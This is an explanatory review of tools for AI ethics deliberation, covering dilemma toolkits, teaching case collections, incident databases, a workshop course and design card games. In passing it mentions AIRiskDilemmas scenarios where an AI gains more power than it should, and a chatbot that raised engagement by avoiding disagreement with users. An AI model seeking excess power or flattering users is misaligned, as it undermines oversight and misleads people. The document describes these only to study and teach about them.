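### Scale: general or specific data?

Hospitals could get more cases by pooling their data. Fifty hospitals of the same size would record about 200 such cancers in five years, but they can pool only the fields that all of them fill in, and the only field they share may be one that records F or M.

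A specialist gender clinic, by contrast, may have every patient's full hormone history but see hardly any cancers. If the clinic saw four cancers and a model missed two, a standard 95% confidence interval for the model's true miss rate would run from about 7% to 93%. The clinic's patients may also take different hormones from patients elsewhere, so a model that works there could fail in another city.

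The misinformation team chose broad data, covering 41 languages and 115 fact-checking organisations, because the data scientists expected a model trained on one language or topic to do badly on others. Combining the data lost detail. The organisations used different scales, with verdicts such as "mostly true" and "half true", and the team had to reduce them all to "factual", "misinformation" or "other". "Half true" became "misinformation". Domínguez Hernández and colleagues also warn that a platform that applies such a model worldwide can end up making the same decision in countries with different laws and politics.

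### The epistemic dilemma: trust the measurement or question it?

A team that trusts its measurements can count missed cancers, compare two models and find out whether a change helped. Whether a patient has a tumour also doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the hospital's forms.

A critic would first ask whether the letter for sex records sex at birth, legal sex or a receptionist's guess, and then how cancers came to be recorded. The hospital found most of its tumours in people it had invited for screening, so people it never invited look healthier in the data than they are. No error rate calculated from these records would reveal that mistake, because the records contain it.

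Criticism can continue indefinitely, but the hospital still has to send out its invitations. "Has breast tissue" is also a category, with unclear cases after partial surgery, and somebody could object to any replacement.

### How a team is meant to use the dilemmas

Domínguez Hernández and Galanos want teams to record which option they chose and why, so that others can audit the reasons later. They also want teams to look for answers beyond the two options given. They compare the dilemmas to Zen koans, which are short, puzzling questions or stories that a teacher gives a student. Ordinary reasoning doesn't solve a koan, so the student has to find another way of seeing the question.

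In the screening case, the team might write this entry for the opportunity dilemma: "We used the existing records because new ones would take decades to build up. We know the letter is wrong or misleading for some patients. The model may therefore add people to the invitation list but not remove anyone, doctors can refer any patient regardless of the letter, and the intake form now includes an optional question about breast tissue."

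This answer combines parts of both options, and an auditor could check it by looking at the form and at whether the model had removed anyone from the list. An entry that said only "we considered inclusion carefully" would not help the auditor. Even with a specific entry, a team can write down good reasons for something it had already decided to do.

The misinformation group had a similar idea. Domínguez Hernández and Owen (2024) write in *'We have opened a can of worms'* that the group agreed researchers should publish a transparency report with each model. It would explain how the researchers defined the problem and chose the data, and state limitations that might come from their own values, political positions and employers.

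### Are these really dilemmas?

None of the three fits the strict philosophical definition of a dilemma, in which two duties conflict and neither overrides the other. The hospital can start with its existing records and improve its forms at the same time. Scale is a matter of degree, since the team could pool data from one hospital, ten or fifty. The epistemic dilemma isn't a choice between two actions, and a sensible team would trust the cancer diagnoses more than it trusts the letter. The paper's abstract uses more careful wording than its title, calling the first choice a "dilemma", the second a "trade-off" and the third an "epistemic positioning".

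Some apparent trade-offs may not even be that. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, examines the supposed conflicts between accuracy and fairness and between accuracy and interpretability. Let L(h) be the error of a model h, and let h* be the model with the least error. The set of accurate models contains every model whose error is within a small margin ε of the best:

H_A = {h : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε}

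Let H_C be the set of models that meet some further requirement, such as a limit on the gap between groups. The requirement lowers accuracy by more than the margin allows only if H_C contains none of the models whose accuracy is within the margin. Many different models are often about equally accurate, so it is a mistake to assume a conflict without checking whether one of them meets the requirement.

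The hospital could apply the same test to a requirement that the model not use the letter. If a model within half a percentage point of the best meets this requirement, the team loses almost nothing by choosing it.

If none does, the requirement may still be worth the loss. Fazelpour argues that giving up some of one property in a model can serve both of the values that seemed to conflict, because what matters is the effect of the whole decision process. In the hospital's records, unscreened people count as healthy. A model that flags some of them will look less accurate when the team tests it against those records, but it may find more tumours in practice.

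Fazelpour adds that this wider view does not remove value conflicts and often reveals new ones. In the screening case, asking patients about their bodies and hormones helps to protect their health, but it also creates sensitive records that could expose them, and some would rather not be asked. Making the question optional reduces the conflict but does not end it, because patients who decline to answer may get worse predictions. This conflict is closer to an ethical dilemma than any of the three choices about data. A team might discover it while working through the opportunity dilemma, but it might also treat the matter as a question of cost and miss it.

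### Does the third dilemma treat both sides fairly?

The paper calls one position in the epistemic dilemma naive and the other futile, but it describes both in their most extreme forms. Few data scientists believe their data are perfectly neutral, and few critics think measurement is worthless.

Neither caricature fits the misinformation project. The data scientists said that fact-checkers sometimes disagree about a claim, and kept only claims with unanimous verdicts. The group's paper questions the neutrality of fact-checking but says this is "not a relativist attack on expertise and science". According to Domínguez Hernández and Owen, the actual disagreement was narrower. The data scientists thought larger and better-balanced datasets could make up for the tool's limitations in future, while the social scientists thought larger datasets alone could not.

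For most teams, a better third question would be whether more data of the same kind would fix the problem. Another million records marked F or M would not help the hospital, but more records that mention breast tissue would. Both sides can accept that answer, and the team then knows what to do next.

### When should a team stop deliberating?

The toolkit gives no rule for when to stop deliberating. The comparison with koans doesn't help here, because a Zen student has a teacher to judge the answer and usually has no deadline.

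The misinformation group ran into this difficulty. After the group listed the model's problems, one data scientist said, "We have opened a can of worms, what do we do about this?" Domínguez Hernández and Owen write that the group never fully resolved the tensions and did not need to. The group agreed on some recommendations, but the data scientists had their own deadlines and published their first results on the original schedule, without the findings from the discussions.

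Delay can also do harm. If the hospital's model would catch 20 tumours a year that staff now miss, six months of discussion would mean about ten late diagnoses. A simple rule would be to stop discussing a question once none of the remaining answers would change the next step, and to set a date for reopening it. Under that rule, the hospital could launch the model quite soon and continue to argue about the form, provided the model only adds people to the invitation list.

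### Has anyone tested the toolkit?

The paper reports no trial with practitioners, and no later study appears to have tested the three dilemmas or used them in a project. The University of Bristol's page for the paper lists seven citations in Scopus, an index of academic publications. Two later papers by Domínguez Hernández, both on the misinformation project, cite the toolkit as background but do not apply it.

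That project is the closest thing to a test of the toolkit, but it is weak evidence. The group used open-ended meetings and diagrams rather than the three dilemmas, and its four members wrote the main account of the project themselves. They had also volunteered, at a research centre with money set aside for such work. Even with these advantages, the results were mixed. The data scientists published their data collection code so that others could examine their choices, but they considered the wider ethical issues outside the scope of their project.

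## What do the published case collections contain, and how were they written?

Domínguez Hernández and Galanos could keep their three dilemmas short because each team supplies its own facts. A case collection provides both the dilemmas and the facts, describing an organisation, a system, the people it affects and, usually, something that has gone wrong.

Princeton University's *Case Study PDFs* page has six fictional cases from workshops that began in the 2017-18 academic year. *Introduction* (Andes, Wilkens and colleagues, 2024) presents a special issue of the International Review of Information Ethics with nine peer-reviewed case articles. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Stahl, 2023) introduces an open-access book of 19 cases, most of them real, by Bernd Stahl, Doris Schroeder and Rowena Rodrigues. The *Artificial Intelligence* page of Ethics Unwrapped, from the University of Texas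 at Austin, has three cases about real events, with more promised.

| | AI cases | Real or fictional | Main readers | What comes with the cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton University | 6 | Fictional, based on existing technology | Students, practitioners, policymakers | Questions during and after the story |
| Andes and colleagues | 9 articles | Both | Teachers of AI ethics | Questions, activities, further reading, a primer on moral theory |
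| Stahl | 19 | Mostly real | A broad audience, including students | Analysis and possible remedies |
| Ethics Unwrapped | 3 | Real | Students | Questions and sources (in the hiring case) |

The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University publishes shorter cases and a template for writing new ones. Its *Case Studies* page lists some chosen for computing courses, including one on whether OpenAI should have released its early text generator GPT-2. Students analyse the cases using the centre's framework for ethical decisions. The centre also has separate materials for training inside technology companies.

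### How the collections differ

Princeton's cases cover a diabetes app, sound recognition, school data, a police chatbot, hiring and public-sector data. According to *Princeton collaboration brings new insights to the ethics of artificial intelligence* (Sharlach, 2019), the research fellows Chloé Bakalar and Bendert Zevenbergen played key roles in writing them, with input from workshop participants. One case concerns an app that identifies details such as a speaker's gender correctly 99.84% of the time. If ten million people used such an app once a day, it would get about 16,000 of them wrong daily.

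Princeton University's *Case Study Methodology* explains why the cases are five to ten pages long. The writers wanted to include several connected problems and move between the viewpoints of the people involved, so that readers would look for the pressures behind a conflict rather than for someone to blame. Because of this length, participants have to read a case before they meet, which is easier to arrange in a university course than in a team with a deadline.

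Stahl and his co-authors give each issue its own chapter: discrimination, privacy, surveillance capitalism, manipulation, threats to life and security, dignity, and projects meant to do good. Each chapter opens with two or three short cases, assesses them and suggests responses. The discrimination chapter, for example, explains impact assessments. The book sets out the arguments where no tool would settle the matter, as with sex robots. This format helps someone reading alone, though a group may be tempted to adopt the printed answer.

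The journal's nine articles are the most varied. In one, a teacher uses ChatGPT to produce Cree star stories for a class. Another is about a man who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot, and a third is about an imaginary machine that can build anything the laws of nature allow. One article is an activity in which engineering teams imagine a future controversy, and another contains three fictional cases, so the number of cases depends on how they are counted. Andes and colleagues had found plenty of single cases online but no substantial collection devoted to AI. They gave contributors a template to make the articles consistent enough for teaching. The issue also includes a defence of an approach based on the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several basic duties, none of them absolute, and must weigh them in each situation. This approach suits value conflicts well, but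 a team must still decide how much weight to give each duty.

### A Princeton case: "Hiring by Machine"

Princeton University's *Hiring by Machine* (2018) is about Strategeion, a technology company that army veterans founded during the 2008 recession. Its unofficial motto is "leave no one behind", and it hires mostly veterans, partly because they have trouble finding work. After a magazine lists it among the best places to work, it gets almost 100 applications for every job.

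Its engineers build a program called PARiS to sort them. They train it on dozens of CVs from current and former employees whom the company considers either exemplary or especially poor. PARiS then discards any new CV that scores below a threshold. Within weeks its shortlists look like the ones the recruiters would have made, so the recruiters check its work less and less.

Hara, a computer science student who has used a wheelchair all her life, receives a rejection within hours. When a recruiter reads her application himself, he judges her equal to the company's best employees. After much investigation, the engineers find that PARiS had learned to associate sport with being a good employee, because veterans' CVs usually mention it. Hara has never played any sport. The company apologises and offers her an interview, but she declines and files a complaint.

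The case gives three objections to what the company did. Hara lost her chance because of something irrelevant to the job. The company left an important decision about her life to a program that cannot care about applicants or regret a mistake. It also trained PARiS on its employees' CVs without asking them.

#### Where the values collide

The rule about sport is a mistake rather than a dilemma, because the company has no good reason to keep it. Nothing in the story suggests that playing sport makes anyone better at the work.

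The conflict is between two ideas of fairness, favouring people at a disadvantage and judging each applicant purely on merit. Strategeion favours veterans because they are at a disadvantage, and any model that learns from its workforce will tend to score everyone else lower. Judging purely on merit would mean giving up part of the company's mission, but continuing to favour veterans gives a civilian such as Hara a worse chance than an equally good veteran. Some of Hara's supporters want PARiS to favour disabled applicants too, which would extend the company's reasoning to another group. The company would then have to decide how to rank a disabled civilian against a veteran without a disability.

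Five questions interrupt the story. They concern whether publishing source code makes a company trustworthy, what a company loses by hiring only for efficiency, what the engineers could have done about the skewed data, whether indirect discrimination is morally different from an open ban, and whether a hiring manager should look for people who resemble the current staff. Another 11 prompts come at the end. One uses John Rawls's thought experiment, in which readers choose hiring rules without knowing who they will be in the resulting society. Another is based on the fact that PARiS agreed with the human recruiters, who may therefore have had the same bias.

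#### What the case leaves out

The case gives no error rates and describes only one rejected applicant, Hara, so readers can't tell whether PARiS discarded one strong candidate or hundreds, or how much it would cost to find out.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that PARiS discarded 4,500 of 5,000 applications for 50 jobs. Recruiters could read a random 200 of the discarded CVs in about 33 hours, at ten minutes each. If four were strong, the best estimate would be that PARiS had discarded about 90 strong candidates, with a plausible range of about 25 to 225. The company would then have good reason to rebuild the system. If the recruiters found almost no strong CVs, the company might keep PARiS and let rejected applicants ask for a human review. The story mentions only two options, training PARiS on more varied data and hiring a more varied workforce. Readers need this kind of information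 to compare those options with others.

The legal discussion is also incomplete. Strategeion's lawyers think the company is safe because PARiS did not discriminate intentionally. But the Americans with Disabilities Act restricts selection criteria that tend to screen out disabled people, whatever the employer intended, unless the criteria are related to the job and necessary for the business. It would be hard to show that a rule about sport meets both conditions.

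For practitioners, the biggest gap in the story is its account of the design stage. One sentence covers the engineers' choice of method, saying that they weighed several options. Readers don't learn what the other options were, who set the threshold or whether anyone objected. They start discussing the case after the harm has happened, when it is fairly easy to say that someone should have checked.

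### The same problem as a real case

Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Fairness* (2025), by Robert Prentice, covers a similar topic in two pages. Around 2014 Amazon began building models to review CVs and trained them on ten years of applications, most of them from men. The models marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon made the models neutral to those terms but dropped the project because it could not be sure they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. A short case in Stahl's book closely matches this story.

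This ending answers a question that the Princeton case leaves open, which is whether removing the rule about sport from PARiS would be enough. It might not be, because other details in a CV can carry the same information.

Prentice then describes a similar failure at Google, but this half of the case is weaker. The only source he quotes for it is a post by Hyer, a company that offers an app for matching employers and workers. He also attributes Amazon's failure to biased training data and Google's to "algorithmic bias", but the distinction doesn't hold because, in his account, Google's engineers also trained their model on past hiring decisions. A careful student could discover both problems by following the list of sources. This is one of the best arguments for using real cases, since students can't check the facts of an invented one such as PARiS.

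The nine discussion questions are mostly about remedies. One is whether a human should make the final decision, with a note that recruiters in one study followed AI recommendations 85% of the time. Another is how firms should balance bias against accuracy. The first question, however, is about blame, namely whether Amazon and Google acted in good faith.

### Fictional or real?

Princeton's writers chose fiction and based it on existing technology, which they say helped them avoid sensationalism. Stahl prefers real experience because it is more nuanced and shows what the general principles mean in practice. Neither supports the choice by comparing what readers learn from fiction and from real experience.

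Because Strategeion is fictional, engineers can criticise it at work without accusing a colleague or revealing a client's secrets. A fiction writer can also give every side a good argument, which news reports seldom do, and can end the story before the outcome is known. Readers of the Amazon case already know that the company abandoned its tool, so that decision is likely to seem more obvious than it was.

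The disadvantage of an invented case is that the writer decides which facts it includes. Strategeion's engineers find a single clear cause for Hara's rejection, while Amazon's engineers could not rule out causes they hadn't found. A team that practises only on invented cases may come to expect such clear explanations.

A sensible course would use fictional cases to practise making decisions and real cases to learn how systems fail. The fictional cases would be better if they included the numbers that a real team would have or could collect.

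### Incident repositories

An incident repository is a database of reported harms or failures involving AI systems. The best known is probably the AI Incident Database, which collects reports so that people can learn what might go wrong when they deploy a system. Repositories contain far more cases than any of the teaching collections, but their entries are rarely dilemmas.

Knight, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Learning about AI ethics from cases*, examined how 14 repositories, last updated in early 2023 or before, label their cases with fields such as type of harm or country. They looked in these fields for three things that would help someone learn ethics: the concepts and principles involved; the perspectives of different people and the tensions between principles; and the connections to similar cases.

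Ten of the 14 collections had fields for the issues at stake, usually harms. Only one, a casebook by the technology company Fujitsu, referred explicitly to ethics. None had a field for dilemmas or tensions between principles, and none recorded how the different people involved saw the issue. Twelve linked to further details or related cases, but the links mostly led to more reports of the same event or a very similar one.

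The researchers then collected 100 cases about education from eight repositories and closely read seven entries on software that rates teachers. Six entries raised concerns about transparency, and only one raised concerns about privacy. News coverage focused on teachers who had suffered from the ratings and included little about why schools had introduced them. Only one report mentioned that some of these systems adjust a teacher's score for the pupils' backgrounds, which is meant to be fairer to teachers in poor districts.

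That omission makes a possible dilemma read as a simple story of harm. Suppose a school dismisses a teacher because of a score that she cannot inspect. An incident report records the dismissal, the software and perhaps a lawsuit. A writer who wanted to present the case as a dilemma would have to add what the school was trying to achieve, such as finding out which pupils were getting poor teaching, and what it would lose by giving up the score. Relying on head teachers' classroom visits instead might make decisions easier to challenge but also more open to favouritism.

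Knight and colleagues suggest that repositories add the principles in conflict, the views of the people involved, the consequences of putting one value first, and examples of comparable places that did without the system. Someone would have to research and write this for each entry, which may be why repositories with many cases record only harms. The entries come mostly from the news, so problems too slow or too dull to be reported are likely to be missing.

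Incidents are still valuable to a team designing a system because, unlike fictional cases, they are evidence that a failure can happen. A team building a CV filter would benefit from looking up incidents involving earlier hiring tools before discussing what fairness means.

### Dilemmas written to test language models

Some collections of dilemmas, such as AIRiskDilemmas, which Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues published in 2025, are for testing AI systems rather than teaching people. Its scenarios set values against each other in situations that involve risks from AI, such as a system gaining more power than it should have. Researchers record which action a language model chooses in each of many dilemmas and use the totals to estimate which values the model prioritizes. Fixed options suit this purpose because they make the answers easy to count. People discussing a case may reject both options,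 ask for more facts or change sides, and these are often the most useful parts of the discussion. A practitioner might use such a dataset to check a model before release, but the resulting ranking would not measure how well the practitioner reasons.

### Cases that engineers discussed

Academics wrote most of the teaching cases, but *Addressing Ethical Dilemmas in AI* (Association of Nordic Engineers and partners, 2021) started from engineers' concerns. In September 2020, the association and its partners held an online event for members of engineering unions in Denmark, Sweden, Norway, Iceland and Finland and members of the engineering association IEEE from several other countries. Most participants were practitioners.

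The engineers worked in four groups, and each group discussed one real case:

- a companion robot in healthcare
- software that tracks employees' productivity
- a project that collects health data to predict healthy ageing
- algorithms that predict students' exam grades, as in the British controversy of 2020

The organisers used cases so that participants could discuss ethics in a non-judgmental atmosphere and mention their own experience only if they wished. In a second exercise, each group imagined that everyone in the world used the product, and asked what the designers had overlooked and who should be held responsible.

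The engineers talked more about who has to decide than about which value should take priority. They wanted detailed records of design decisions, large-scale testing before launch, a clear division of responsibility, protection for whistleblowers and a "no-blame culture", as in aviation, where people can report mistakes without punishment. Princeton's hiring case includes none of this. Its engineers are helpful, and nobody seems to be under pressure from a manager. In a questionnaire before the event, most respondents knew of several ethical guidelines, but the answers showed that engineers were not actively using many of them.

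The organisers asked about responsibility and accountability, which partly explains the emphasis on those topics. Several participants had helped to write ethical standards for the IEEE, which is unusual for engineers. *Addressing Ethical Dilemmas in AI* is best read as a record of the participants' discussion. It names the four cases but doesn't describe them in enough detail for another team to use.

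### A training session built from cases

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) presents a three-hour training session built around cases. Prégent and Grinbaum, of the French public research centre CEA-Saclay, based the scenarios on six real uses of AI from a European project called AIOLIA.

Participants practise identifying ethical issues in a case, linking each issue to one of seven general requirements, choosing measures to deal with it, and looking for tensions between the requirements. The requirements come from a self-assessment list that a European Commission expert group published in 2020. In short form, they are human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability.

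#### Short dilemmas and mock reviews

The short dilemmas serve as a warm-up or an exercise for beginners. In one, a chatbot user who is panicking asks for privacy, and participants discuss whether the chatbot should alert someone such as a parent or doctor. In another, an empty driverless car at a red light calculates that a second car is about to hit a pedestrian. The empty car can drive forward to block the second car or stay where it is.

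A third dilemma is a conversation in which a manager tells Evelyn, an executive assistant with 20 years' service, that he is leaving her off a new committee, and she resigns. His reason is that a security system has flagged her as too ready to follow instructions from the top, which might make her easy for a fraudster to trick.

The same story appears again as a mock review, in which participants act as ethics reviewers of a proposed system. This time they get a project description and a sample of the security dashboard, which rates the employee 90 out of 100 for susceptibility to fraudulent emails, partly because she answers executives within three minutes and uses phrases such as "right away". They also learn that nobody had warned her the score could affect her committee seat, that she had no way to appeal, and that clicks on test emails fell by 19% during the pilot.

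Given these details, the company could probably keep the software's benefit without using the scores to choose committee members. The developer describes the software as support for security awareness and reducing risk, and nothing suggests that the 19% improvement depended on using the scores that way. Most of the short version's apparent conflict between the company's security and fairness to Evelyn was therefore a false dilemma, in the Nuffield Foundation's terms. It is still an open question whether an employer should monitor how deferentially its staff write emails at all.

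Other mock reviews are harder to resolve. In one, an AI system drafts reports on chest X-rays that look healthy, and a radiologist can approve each draft with one click. The hospitals hope to handle up to 40% of reports this way. This would free time for difficult cases, but one-click approval would also make it easy to approve a mistake. Another review concerns a home chatbot for families with children. In its pilot, engagement rose by 42% when the chatbot avoided disagreeing with people.

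#### RoboCab

In the design exercises, participants act as the engineers. RoboCab is a fictional driverless taxi service with a remote operator who can step in. Participants read about two incidents.

On a rainy evening, an elderly patient recovering from surgery asks for a taxi at a hospital's main entrance. The taxi chooses a bay around the corner because the entrance is a restricted emergency zone. The patient replies that this is inconvenient, and the app offers the entrance instead. The taxi then stops in the way of an ambulance, and the operator moves it only after two minutes.

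In the second incident, a passenger at an airport can't open the boot, which contains a suitcase with medication. The app shows a normal end to the trip and the taxi drives away. The passenger calls support at once, but the operator doesn't send the taxi back. The company records the suitcase as lost property, and the passenger gets it back two days later.

Only the hospital incident involves much conflict between values, because a pickup that is easy for a frail patient can put an ambulance patient at risk. The airport incident is mainly a case of bad design. Including both kinds is realistic, because teams also have to tell hard choices from ordinary faults.

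#### The checklist and the limit of eight measures

Participants get a checklist of 21 questions, such as whether supervisors can override the system, with three questions for each requirement. Reviewers get six more about the project's context. Critics say that checklists encourage people to tick boxes, so Prégent and Grinbaum deliberately left theirs incomplete and have groups debate the questions.

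The next step is a list of 119 possible measures. Some are technical, such as displaying a confidence score, others are organisational, such as making someone responsible for monitoring signs of harm, and some are both. Each group may choose at most eight. Without the limit, participants often want dozens, which lets them avoid deciding what matters most.

The limit is simple and clever, but it applies to the number of measures, not the work they require. Promoting a "safety-first culture" and setting a date for deleting data each use one of the eight places. A group can therefore choose eight broad measures and give up very little. A limit on weeks of engineering time would force harder choices.

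The trainers' guide for RoboCab gives eight example measures, including a safety-first culture, clear responsibilities for oversight and explanations of the system's behaviour. It leaves out Measure 8 on the list, under which certain failures automatically bring in a human or stop the system. That measure could have kept the taxi at the airport when the boot failed to open, and might have brought the operator in sooner at the hospital. The guide offers its examples only as suggestions, but a trainer could compare them with Measure 8 to show why a specific measure is often more useful than a general one.

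The exercise also assumes that the project will go ahead. Participants may conclude that the company should abandon the system, but they must then explain why no set of measures would be enough. This demand is fair, though it puts the burden of proof on those who object.

The timetable is also tight. The guide divides all 90 minutes of group work into five for reading, 30 for finding issues, 10 for linking them to requirements and 45 for choosing measures. Discussing tensions takes at least another 15 minutes and happens only "if time remains". A session can therefore end before participants reach the part that most resembles a dilemma, although the limit of eight will have made them weigh some priorities.

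### What the trainers saw in eleven pilots

Prégent and Grinbaum ran eleven pilot sessions between April and October 2026, with 432 participants in total.

| Audience | Sessions | Participants | Exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 4 | 298 | Dilemmas, mock reviews, design |
| Members of research ethics committees | 3 | 62 | Mock reviews |
| EU ethics experts | 2 | 39 | Mock reviews |
| Policymakers | 1 | 18 | Mock reviews, design |
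| AI researchers and engineers | 1 | 15 | Dilemmas, design |

A single session for French engineering students accounts for 250 of the participants. They worked in ten groups of 25, although the recommended maximum is seven people per group. Only 15 participants, or about 3%, were in the session for working AI researchers and engineers.

The trainers noticed that beginners tended to reach quick and extreme conclusions. Some argued that nobody should build a system that carries a risk of bias. Others thought that a patient who trusts a doctor need not worry about an AI system the doctor calls safe. Beginners also deferred to more experienced members of their group. The trainers recommend asking people what would change their minds, or whether their argument would still hold in different circumstances.

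Participants also started from different values depending on their profession. Lawyers quickly turned to privacy and discrimination, many AI researchers and engineers started with technical safety, and policymakers and people from civil society often started with discrimination and well-being. Engineers sometimes picked one technical problem and spent most of their time on it. Reviewers often wanted to fix everything at once and had trouble judging which measures were feasible. If these patterns are common, a team of only engineers could have a good discussion and still miss whole categories of harm.

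Participants found it hard to put tensions between requirements into words. The trainers therefore moved that task to the end, because people see a conflict more easily once they have concrete measures in front of them. For example, detailed logs make a system easier to audit but also store more information about its users. Participants struggled even to link an issue to a requirement, and the same issue could move from privacy to well-being during a discussion.

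These are informal impressions from people who were testing their own materials. Prégent and Grinbaum give no counts for any of the patterns, and their observations about engineers come from one small session and from students. They made several changes to the exercises after the pilots but did not measure whether anyone learned anything. They leave for future studies the question of whether the training helps people deal with ethical issues when they design real systems.

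## How do card decks, games and checklists structure a discussion?

In any open discussion, beginners can defer to experienced people and the group can fix on one problem, as Prégent and Grinbaum saw in their pilots. In an invented example, a company is building a ceiling sensor to detect when an older person living alone has fallen. When the team meets to discuss ethics, the lead engineer says the main risk is false alarms. The team spends the whole hour on them, and a junior tester who wonders what else the sensor records never mentions it.

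The tester may have good reason to keep quiet. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) quotes a technology worker who heard senior employees tell a room full of junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry about their careers. The worker called this "an easy thing to say for a senior level person". Many people also avoid conflict by nature, according to *Responsible innovation*, a Microsoft article about the company's design tools.

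When each person in a discussion holds different cards, everyone has something to say. Writing before talking lets people form a view before the most confident person speaks. In a game, a player with an assigned role can make a criticism without having to present it as their own view. A checklist of topics moves the group on from the first issue, but it also makes anything missing from the list easier to overlook.

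### Judgment Call

Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy (2019), in *Judgment Call the Game*, combined value sensitive design with design fiction, in which designers imagine a future product in use so that they can examine its effects. Microsoft offers the game to product teams. Its value cards cover the company's six principles for AI: fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency, inclusion, and accountability. A game goes like this:

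1. The team picks a product and lists its stakeholders. Besides direct and indirect stakeholders, these include excluded ones, who cannot use the product, for instance because of a disability.
2. Each player draws a stakeholder, a value and a rating, which sets how positive the stakeholder feels.
3. Each player writes a product review in that stakeholder's voice, about that value and with that rating.
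4. The players share the reviews and group the problems that recur.
5. They propose solutions, such as a change to the design or a new company policy.

In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) built a version in which language models play some of the participants. They kept the original timings of 10 to 15 minutes each for listing stakeholders, writing reviews, identifying problems and finding solutions.

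IoF2020's *Review Break*, an adaptation for smart farming, has the fullest rules. Three to eight people play two or three rounds. One player then collects the reviews, shuffles them and hands them out again, so that players mostly read out someone else's. The reviews are not truly anonymous, because players may lay their cards open on the table while they write. Drawing the cards at random probably protects players more, since a junior employee who writes an angry one-star review can say that the cards they drew called for it.

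#### A sample round

Suppose four people from the fall-sensor company play a round. They list six stakeholders: the resident, her daughter (who gets alerts on her phone), a visiting carer, an ambulance dispatcher, a burglar, and people who can't use the sensor because they have no internet. The draw and the reviews follow.

| Player | Stakeholder and value | Stars | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead engineer | Carer, accountability | 1 | "The log said I left 12 minutes early. I was in the garden hanging out the washing. The family complained, and nobody could tell me who checks the log." |
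| Junior tester | Burglar, privacy and security | 5 | "I guessed the daughter's password. Now the app tells me when the flat is empty." |
| Product manager | Dispatcher, reliability and safety | 2 | "Three calls from this flat in a month. It was the dog every time." |
| Salesperson | Daughter, transparency | 4 | "I can see every movement that led to an alert. Mum can't, because she doesn't have the app." |

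False alarms still come up, but only in one review. The other three are about the log of movements in the flat, which the tester had been wondering about. A rating expresses the stakeholder's own satisfaction, so the burglar's five stars are bad news for everyone else. IoF2020's rules use a hacker to illustrate the same point.

The team then looks for solutions. To deal with the dog, the team could have the sensor ask aloud whether the resident is all right and call an ambulance only if she doesn't answer within 30 seconds, but an unconscious resident would then wait 30 seconds longer. The company could also delete the log every night. That would help the carer and leave less information for the burglar, but the daughter would lose a record that reassures her. The team has found a value conflict that the rules don't resolve. In *Review Break*, the group wins if it has rich discussions and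 considers next steps. The rules suggest giving the reviews to whoever is responsible for developing the product.

Random draws move a group away from its first idea, but they don't guarantee that it reaches the most serious problem. Six stakeholders, six values and five ratings make 180 possible hands, and four players would see at most 12 of them in three rounds. A team using the Microsoft cards is also less likely to discuss how much electricity the sensor uses, because sustainability is not one of Microsoft's six principles. *Review Break* includes sustainability, following European policy on responsible innovation.

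The reviews are also guesses. A real carer might not mind the log but object strongly to a sensor in the bathroom. Microsoft warns that Judgment Call is no replacement for user research. It also offers Community Jury, in which people affected by a technology meet the product team for one and a half to three hours, with a neutral moderator. The game is useful preparation for such a meeting because the team arrives with better questions.

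### The Moral-IT deck

Lachlan Urquhart and Peter Craigon designed the 52 cards described in *The Moral-IT Deck* to look like ordinary playing cards, with suits for security, privacy, law and ethics. They drew the topics from their own backgrounds in computing, law and design, and included blank cards for anything missing. Most cards pair a principle with a question meant to require an explanation, though players could answer some of these questions with just a yes. The aces have more provocative questions, such as "What's the most embarrassing thing about your technology?"

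Players use the cards with a large board. They describe their technology and write down its main ethical risk. They then choose about five cards related to that risk and arrange them from least to most important. Below each card, they note their reasons, a safeguard, and anything that could prevent the safeguard from working, such as cost or the law.

Urquhart and Craigon tried this in five workshops with 20 people, which lasted two and a half hours on average. Four groups were academics and the fifth was four people from industry. Groups commonly divided the deck among their members, and each person sorted their share before proposing cards to the others. Nobody had seen the whole deck, so people had to listen to one another. The industry group also compared cards in pairs. For example, it preferred "location privacy" to "data security" because location was the more specific concern for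 a product that tracked people's movements.

Urquhart and Craigon, who designed the cards, concluded that they "levelled the playing field" and made it harder for individuals to dominate. The method makes this plausible, but they had no groups without cards for comparison, and one of their own examples is ambiguous. When the industry group was debating whether bias or autonomy mattered more, one member said she felt bias was "in ethical terms the worst". A colleague said she had "trumped" them, and another gave way. Urquhart and Craigon present this as agreement through shared understanding, but the group may instead have deferred to the person with the strongest feelings.

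They also found that a group's starting point shaped the rest of its discussion. One group building an emotion-sensing system believed its own intentions were good and worried that users would misunderstand the system, so it mostly discussed how to explain it. The board may make this problem worse, because players must name the main risk before they choose any cards. The fall-sensor team would write "false alarms" and then look for five cards about false alarms. Dealing the cards before players name a risk would be an easy improvement.

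### The Data Ethics Decision Aid

The Data Ethics Decision Aid, or DEDA, is a table-sized poster covered in questions. It comes from Dutch local government, which took over most social welfare tasks in 2014 and 2015 and began using more data to cope with the work. Franzke, Muis and Schäfer (2021), in *Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA)*, point out that much of what officials could do with data was legal but not necessarily right, and that existing ethical frameworks were too abstract to help. Between 2016 and 2018, the researchers interviewed staff at the municipality of Utrecht, built a prototype, and revised it in two rounds with civil servants. Several municipalities and a national ministry have since used it.

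The current handbook, Utrecht University Data School's *Data Ethics Decision Aid* (2026), describes a three- to four-hour session in which four to eight people from different disciplines examine a real project from their own organisation. They work through five technical topics (data sources, algorithms, anonymisation, visualisation, and access and reuse) and five social ones (privacy, bias, communication, organisation and future scenarios), and write their answers on sticky notes. At the end they consider which values matter to the organisation and the project team, and decide what to do about the problems they found.

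One of the handbook's examples is a traffic plan that relies on data from smartphones. Under data sources, the group would discuss where the data came from and who is missing from them, such as elderly people without smartphones. If nobody knows how many people are missing, finding out becomes an action point. The same applies to any other question the group can't answer. An earlier version of the poster, Utrecht University Data School's *Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA)* (2022), also includes an instruction to choose one person to record the answers.

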